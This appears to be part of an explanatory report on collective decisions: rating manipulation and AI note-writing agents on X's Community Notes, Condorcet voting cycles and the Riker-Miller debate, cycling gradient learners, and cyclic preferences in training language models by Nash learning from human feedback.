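Blocking a note is easier than publishing one, because a group only has to keep its own side from agreeing and doesn't need support from people who usually oppose it. Researchers at the Tow Center, writing in Columbia Journalism Review, describe a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful after X had begun showing it. X stopped showing the note about a day later, though the researchers can't prove that the appeal was the cause. They found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and one other.

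A few very active people also have a lot of influence, even without coordinating. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, reran X's scoring code after deleting the ratings of the ten most active raters. Of the 152,565 notes that X would otherwise show, 4,587 were no longer shown. Nudo and colleagues call the system structurally unstable, which seems too strong when 97% of the notes remained. They also let the code rescore old notes, whose status X normally locks after two weeks. Still, ten people out of 1.3 million should not determine whether thousands of notes are shown, and the most active raters are more partisan than the rest.

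The model accounts for raters' viewpoints but otherwise gives every rater equal influence, however careless. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes also estimating each rater's quality, to make manipulation harder.

### AI agents that write notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI agents that propose notes, but only people can rate the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had recommended this division of labour. The agents have become the main source of notes. In June 2026, SpaceXAI's own agent, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed.

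From September 2025 to March 2026, X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. The AI writers may have picked easier posts, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared 1,614 notes by one AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts and found that raters across the political spectrum judged the AI notes more favourably.

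The Community Writer gets its results partly by dropping unpromising posts and notes early. It predicts which posts are likely to produce a successful note, drafts several versions and discards the weak ones. After submitting a note, it checks the ratings every minute, sorted by the raters' viewpoints, and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' scarce time, but it may also remove an accurate note before the side that dislikes it has had time to reconsider.

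X's quotas push all AI writers toward topics whose notes are shown more often. A writer's quota depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that X shows minus the share that raters reject. By the published formula, a hit rate of 7% allows at most 29 notes a day, while 20% allows 500. X shows about 7% of notes on elections and 27% of those on scams, so an agent that specialises in elections will struggle to raise its quota. DiResta built one for the 2026 midterms, described in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. To raise its output, the bot began writing about health, where its notes on harmless questions such as the causes of body odour did well but those on the safety of COVID vaccines did not.

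### Who can change the rules

X publishes the code and the ratings, so anyone can inspect the scoring. Few systems that decide what people see online are this open. *Request a Note* (2025) used the published code and ratings to reproduce 99.7% of the notes' statuses.

Raters decide what happens to individual notes, but X alone sets the threshold, the filters and the quotas, and it could stop publishing the data. On 14 June 2026, the public release contained the 212.9 million usable ratings that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed, but by 5 July it contained only 55.7 million. X keeps only the latest release online, so nobody can now download the data needed to repeat their full analysis.

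### Silence and trust

The best argument for withholding contested notes is that notes only work if people believe them. In a 2019 survey cited by Bertani and colleagues, about half of Americans thought fact-checkers were biased. Drolsbach and colleagues, in a study summarised by Miller and colleagues, found that people trusted notes that explained the context more than generic warnings. The rule also blocks bad notes. Eight of the 60 notes in the Los Angeles case defended the false claim, and a determined crowd might have published those under a looser rule.

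But readers who learn that X corrects false posts may take the absence of a note as a sign that a post is true. Andreou and Sirivianos point to an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones look more accurate. The think tank ISD likewise says that the features that make notes credible limit what they can do about polarising content.

The evidence on trust doesn't settle this, because it concerns notes that people saw. It doesn't show how far trust would fall if X also displayed notes that one side rejects. Showing no note is easier to defend when people disagree about values, such as whether a street should be closed to cars, than when they disagree about a vote count that anyone can look up. The bridging rule treats both kinds of disagreement alike. For election results, X could let professional fact-checkers publish a correction when the official record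 is clear, and keep the bridging rule for other notes. It could also tell readers when a post has notes on which raters disagree, so that the conflict is at least visible.

Meta has introduced a similar system, which faces the opposite risk in some countries. Meta's Oversight Board warns that the programme could publish misleading notes where the media aren't free or where organised disinformation networks operate. If a network can supply raters who pretend to disagree and then approve the same false note, it is better for the system to publish no note.

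## Conflicts with no settled outcome: voting cycles and learning cycles

Community Notes can leave a dispute without a verdict, but a town council has to decide whether to close Mill Street, because the street is either open or closed while the members argue. Majority voting gives the council a decision every time, but the council may keep replacing one decision with another indefinitely, even if nobody's preferences change.

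### How a majority can go round in circles

Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* gives the example of three friends choosing a pie for a picnic:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | apple | blueberry | cherry |
| Voter 2 | blueberry | cherry | apple |
| Voter 3 | cherry | apple | blueberry |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer apple to blueberry, voters 1 and 2 prefer blueberry to cherry, and voters 2 and 3 prefer cherry to apple. Although each friend's ranking is consistent, the majority preferences form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it. Whichever pie the friends pick, two of them would rather have another. If they vote on two pies and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the pie.

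Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when policies differ in several ways at once and majorities cycle, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, including one that everybody likes less than the policy they started with. This contradicted the economist Gordon Tullock's 1967 argument that cycles hardly matter because they would involve only a small range of similar policies.

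For example, three people have 3 units of money each. Somebody proposes giving them 4, 4 and 0 instead, and the first two vote for it. The next proposal is 5, 0 and 1, which the first and third prefer. The last is 0, 1 and 2, which the second and third prefer. All three are now worse off than at the start, and six of the nine units have been lost.

McKelvey's result, often called the "chaos theorem", shows how far someone who controls the agenda could lead voters who always pick the better of the two options in front of them. It doesn't predict random policies, as Law & Liberty points out. Voters who looked ahead might refuse the first step. If anyone can make proposals, somebody can also suggest going back to 3 units each, and all three voters will agree.

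### Why unsettled outcomes might keep losers loyal

The political scientist William Riker took cycles as bad news for democracy. In 1982, Riker argued that if the result depends on the order of the votes, it is arbitrary and can't express the will of the people. The following year, Miller drew nearly the opposite conclusion in "Pluralism and Social Choice". The argument has four steps:

1. People disagree about many issues, and the divisions cut across one another, so opponents on one issue may be allies on the next.
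2. Most people therefore win on some issues and lose on others, and few lose on everything.
3. Cross-cutting divisions also allow people who are in the minority on different issues to join forces, which can produce a cycle.
4. In a cycle, some majority can defeat any winning programme. The losers have a reason to stay in the system and look for new allies.

*Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (Miller, 1992) sets out the mathematics behind these steps. Suppose 60% of people win on each of two issues. If the same people win both times, 40% lose both. If views on the two issues are unrelated, 36% win both, 48% win one and 16% lose both. The average person wins 1.2 issues either way, so cross-cutting divisions spread the wins more evenly without increasing the total. With ten such issues and unrelated views, about one person in 10,000 would lose all ten.

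For the third step, Miller uses an example with three voters and two issues. In this version, the voters are Ana, Ben and Cara, and the issues are closing Mill Street and building a swimming pool. Ana wants both. Ben wants the pool but cares more about keeping the street open. Cara wants the street closed but cares more about stopping the pool.

If they vote on each issue separately, both plans pass by two to one. But Ben and Cara have each lost on the issue that matters most to them, so they would rather have neither plan than both, and their two votes are enough to cancel them. Ana can then offer Cara a closed street without a pool, which they both prefer to neither plan. Ana and Ben then have a majority for adding the pool, which brings the group back to having both plans.

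A cycle guarantees that nobody loses every vote. If someone did, the majority's preferences would be the exact reverse of that person's ranking, and reversing a ranking can't create a cycle. However, Miller also shows that with four or more options, a group can have no cycle and still have nobody who loses every vote, so a society can protect its losers without unsettled outcomes.

### When minorities can join forces

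Cross-cutting divisions make a cycle possible but don't ensure one. In the example with 60% majorities and unrelated views, the 16% who lost both issues will vote to overturn both decisions. They need another 34% of the population, which has to come from the 48% who won one issue and lost the other. About 71% of that group must care more about the issue they lost. If the group divides evenly, only 40% of the population supports overturning the decisions, so both decisions stand.

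The political scientist Tse-min Lin found in 1991 that less cross-cutting can sometimes make such coalitions more likely, which seemed to contradict the 1983 argument. Miller replied that two patterns count as less cross-cutting. If the same people lose on both issues, the 60% who win both can block any coalition. But if losing on one issue makes people less likely to lose on the other, a coalition becomes slightly easier to form. In the extreme case, nobody loses both, the middle group who lose exactly one issue grows to 80% of the population, and only 62.5% of them have to care more about the issue they lost.

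The second step of the argument is therefore better supported than the third. Divisions that cut across one another are enough to spread wins more evenly, but cycles also require people to feel strongly about the right issues. Miller adds that spreading satisfaction evenly probably won't stabilize a system if everyone gets very little.

### What real votes show

Researchers who have looked for cycles in real group decisions have found very few, though some may go unnoticed. Grofman and Uhlaner consider lasting decisions so common that they set out to explain them. One explanation, from Kenneth Shepsle, is that institutions such as legislative committees limit which proposals come to a vote.

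This evidence weakens both sides' arguments. If cycles are rare, few results are arbitrary in Riker's sense, though an agenda setter may still have influenced some of them. But rare cycles are unlikely to be the main reason that losers stay loyal. The even spread of wins could still be a reason, but counting cycles can't test that. A test would have to compare how losers behave in societies with similar voting rules but different patterns of division.

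Riker and Miller also apply different standards. Riker asks whether a decision expresses what the voters want, while Miller questions whether a society should aim for collective preferences as consistent as one person's. Both can be right about the same vote, because a decision about a swimming pool may be arbitrary and still leave everyone willing to vote again.

The two standards lead to different advice. Riker and Barry Weingast proposed that courts should review laws more strictly because majorities are unstable. Law & Liberty's *Does "Social Choice" Theory Support Heightened Judicial Review?* questions this, because a majority's stability doesn't show whether its laws are constitutional. A permanent majority may be the greater danger to a minority's rights. In the eighteenth century, James Madison made a related argument for the United States Constitution, that one faction would find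 it hard to dominate a large republic with many factions. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes extending constitutional checks and balances to AI, with advanced systems as a fourth power alongside people, states and enterprises.

Miller's argument also depends on later majorities being able to reverse decisions. A new council can reopen Mill Street, but it can't easily restore a demolished building. If the last council abolished elections, there is no later vote that the losers could win.

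### Two learners that spiral outwards

Learning programs can also cycle. Suppose one program adjusts a number x to minimize the product xy, while another adjusts y to maximize it. The equilibrium is where both numbers are zero, because neither program can gain by changing only its own number.

Each program learns by gradient steps, which means that it moves its number in the direction that improves its own result. If both move at once, with a step size of 0.1, the updates are

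new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x.

Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the programs move to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and so on around the equilibrium. The squared distance from the equilibrium after a step is

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²),

because the terms −0.2xy and +0.2xy cancel. The distance itself therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 1.005, at every step. A full circuit takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further out than it began. After 1,000 steps, the distance has grown about 145-fold.

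The programs move away from the equilibrium because each step is at a right angle to the line from the equilibrium to their current position. A straight step in that direction always ends slightly outside the circle they were on. Each program adjusts its number to improve its result against the other's current number, but the other number changes in the same step.

Smaller steps slow the spiral without stopping it. With steps of 0.01, the programs need 10,000 steps to cover roughly the same number of circuits, and the distance grows by a factor of 1.65. The distance stays constant only if the programs adjust continuously, like the learners Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied.

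### Averaging, looking ahead and anchoring

One remedy is to use the average of all the positions the programs have passed through. As they circle the equilibrium, positions on opposite sides largely cancel out. With 10,000 steps of 0.01, the average is less than 0.03 from the equilibrium, although the programs end 1.65 away. But if the spiral grows too fast, the latest circuits dominate the average. With 1,000 steps of 0.1, the average ends about 1.4 away, further than the starting point. So averaging needs small steps, or some other limit on how far the programs can go.

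Two other remedies use an estimate of the opponent's next move. An optimistic update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which assumes the opponent will keep moving as it has been. The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradients there, and uses them to take the real step from the original point. Both methods turn the steps slightly inwards.

Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed anchor. With an anchor at zero, a penalty of strength s and a step size of 0.1, each step also shrinks both numbers by a fraction 0.1s. The table compares the methods at this step size, from a starting distance of 1.

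| Method | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | 145 |
| Regularisation, strength 0.02 | 20 |
| Regularisation, strength 0.1 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic updates | 0.006 |
| Extragradient | 0.007 |

A penalty weaker than about 0.05 only slows the spiral. Regularisation can also move the point where the programs settle. If the anchor is at (1, 1) instead of zero, a penalty of 0.1 makes them settle about 0.14 from the true equilibrium. Optimistic and extragradient updates do not move the equilibrium, but they depend on predicting the opponent's next move reasonably well.

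### Training a model on preferences that cycle

Voting cycles and learning cycles can both arise when developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model gives each answer a score, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. But if most people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match these preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself.

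Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. They also show that, with at least three raters and a standard random model of how people rank answers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 very quickly as the number of answers grows, though a small set of answers may contain none.

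Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed an alternative that needs no scores. Developers train a preference model that takes two answers and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. They then treat training as a game between two policies, where the policy that produces the preferred answer wins. The goal is the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time.

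Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three groups of people. In a version with simple numbers, 32% of people prefer A to B, 34% prefer B to C, and the remaining 34% prefer C to A. Each group has no preference between the options in the other two pairs and chooses at random. The result is a cycle in which A beats B by 66% to 34%, while B beats C and C beats A, each by 67% to 33%.

On average, B does slightly better than the others, so a model that maximises a reward score gives B every time. If the first group grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each, the model switches entirely to A. The Nash policy gives A and B 34% of the time each and C 32%. After the change, it gives A and B 33% each and C 34%, so a small shift in opinion changes the Nash policy only slightly.

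However, the Nash policy doesn't always protect minorities. Liu and colleagues prove that it mixes answers exactly when no single answer beats all the others by majority. If there are only two answers and 51% of people prefer the first, the policy always gives the first and never the second. When a minority's favourite is part of a cycle, the policy still gives it some of the time, however few people prefer it.

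### Whether the final model converges

An equilibrium is useful to a developer only if training reaches it. Several early methods guarantee only that the average of all the models produced during training approaches the equilibrium. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, point out that using this average would mean storing and running every past version of a large language model. In practice, the final model therefore has to be good by itself.

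Munos and colleagues achieve this with Nash-MD, in which the model competes against a mixture of its current and original versions. They prove that the final policy converges to the equilibrium of a regularised game, which penalises the model for moving too far from the original. Zhou and colleagues instead use the extragradient method, which reaches the regularised equilibrium at an exponential rate. With a weak enough penalty, the final policy also comes as close as the developer wants to the equilibrium of the game without the penalty. If the preference measurements are noisy, the policy ends up only near the regularised equilibrium.

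They also trained a small version of Google's Gemma 2 on safety questions, using another trained model in place of human judges. After ten passes through the data, the best extragradient version beat the original model in 77.4% of comparisons, and the best Nash-MD version beat it in 72.9%.

Zhou and colleagues report that the judge's preferences were non-transitive, because a model trained by a third method, MPO, had a lower win rate than Nash-MD against the original model but beat Nash-MD directly. However, MPO beat both of the others and Nash-MD beat the original, so the ranking is consistent and there is no Condorcet cycle. The result shows only that a single strength score for each model would predict the win rates badly.

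Simple self-play, where a model competes against its current self, may need a strong penalty to converge. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) proves that the final model converges if the penalty is strong enough, much as the xy game settles only when the penalty exceeds about 0.05. The paper then adds a second anchor, to a recent version of the model. Because this anchor moves with the model, it damps the swings without adding a permanent pull towards a fixed point, and convergence can be proved without a strong penalty.

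Tiapkin and colleagues found that, in a simulated game, the distance from equilibrium rose and fell during training under every competing method they tested. They take this as evidence that their condition on the penalty is necessary. But a model can get temporarily worse and still converge, and elsewhere they leave open whether the condition is only a product of their proof. In a test with Gemma 3 4B, the version with two anchors beat ordinary self-play in 56.3% of comparisons. This suggests that it gives better answers, but win rates don't show whether training has converged.

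*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that optimistic updates can work without a penalty. After an initial phase, the final policy converges to the original equilibrium at an exponential rate. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible answer some probability. This is demanding for a language model, because many strings of words are bad enough to lose to every other answer, and an equilibrium gives such answers no probability.

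### Repeated training can oscillate or collapse

Developers often train a model in rounds. The current model produces answers, people compare them, and developers use the comparisons to train the next model. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse this loop using three settings. The first, α, is how closely the anchor follows the current model, from 0 (the anchor is fixed) to 1 (the anchor is always the latest model). The second, λ, is the share of compared answers that come from the current model. The third, β, is how strongly each round changes the model.

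Suppose three answers form a cycle, and each beats the next with probability ½ + a. The equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time, but a model that starts close to it will keep oscillating if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

When α is 1, this is always true, because the left side is 1 plus the square of aβλ/√3. The factor in the xy game had the same form, 1 plus the square of 0.1, so the model spirals away from equilibrium for the same reason as the two programs. But probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so they can't grow without limit as x and y do.

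Anchoring also helps here. With two-thirds majorities (a = 1/6) and α = 0.5, the model oscillates when βλ is above 9. A separate theorem guarantees that, for the same values, it settles from any starting point when βλ is below about 3.5.

When people's preferences form a clear ranking, the same loop has the opposite problem and can end with a single answer. Suppose there are two answers and 51% of people prefer the first. With β at 10 and α at 1, a model that starts by giving each answer half the time will give the first one 99.3% of the time after 50 rounds. With α at 0.9, it levels off at about 73%. Chen and colleagues prove that the loop ends with a single answer if the anchor always follows the latest model and preferences are at least as strong between answers that are further apart in the ranking.

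They tested the theory on HelpSteer, a set of answers that people had rated for several qualities. They built preference tables for groups of four answers, choosing one quality at random for each pair. After filtering, 118 tables had cycles and 4,924 had a consistent ranking of the kind in the theorem. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, higher settings generally produced larger oscillations in the tables with cycles and collapse towards one answer in those with a consistent ranking.

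These calculations used tables and didn't involve training any language models. The cycles also came partly from switching the quality being compared, so they may not reflect any real group's views. But even this method produced few cycles, so collapse looks like the more common danger for small sets of answers.

When a model oscillates during training, the answer it favours on release depends on when the developer stops training, much as the pie the friends eat depends on the order of votes. Unlike voters, who can try again after losing, users have to wait for the developer to train another version. Releasing the equilibrium mixture would make the stopping date irrelevant, but each user would then get one of the answers by chance.

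### One cycle under different rules

A town could face the same choice between rules if three groups had preferences about the layout of Mill Street like those of the friends choosing a pie. If any majority can call a new vote at any time, the town may rebuild the street again and again. If votes are held only every four years, and the winners can't change the voting rules, the layout still never settles, but every group can expect to get its way eventually. That may be enough to keep all three loyal. Taking turns would give them the same assurance without relying on a cycle.

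If the groups can also buy influence, the conflict may stop being bounded. Suppose each new majority has to spend 10% more on its campaign than the last winners did. Spending then doubles roughly every seven votes, even though the groups' goals haven't changed. A spending limit would stop the escalation without requiring the groups to agree about the street.
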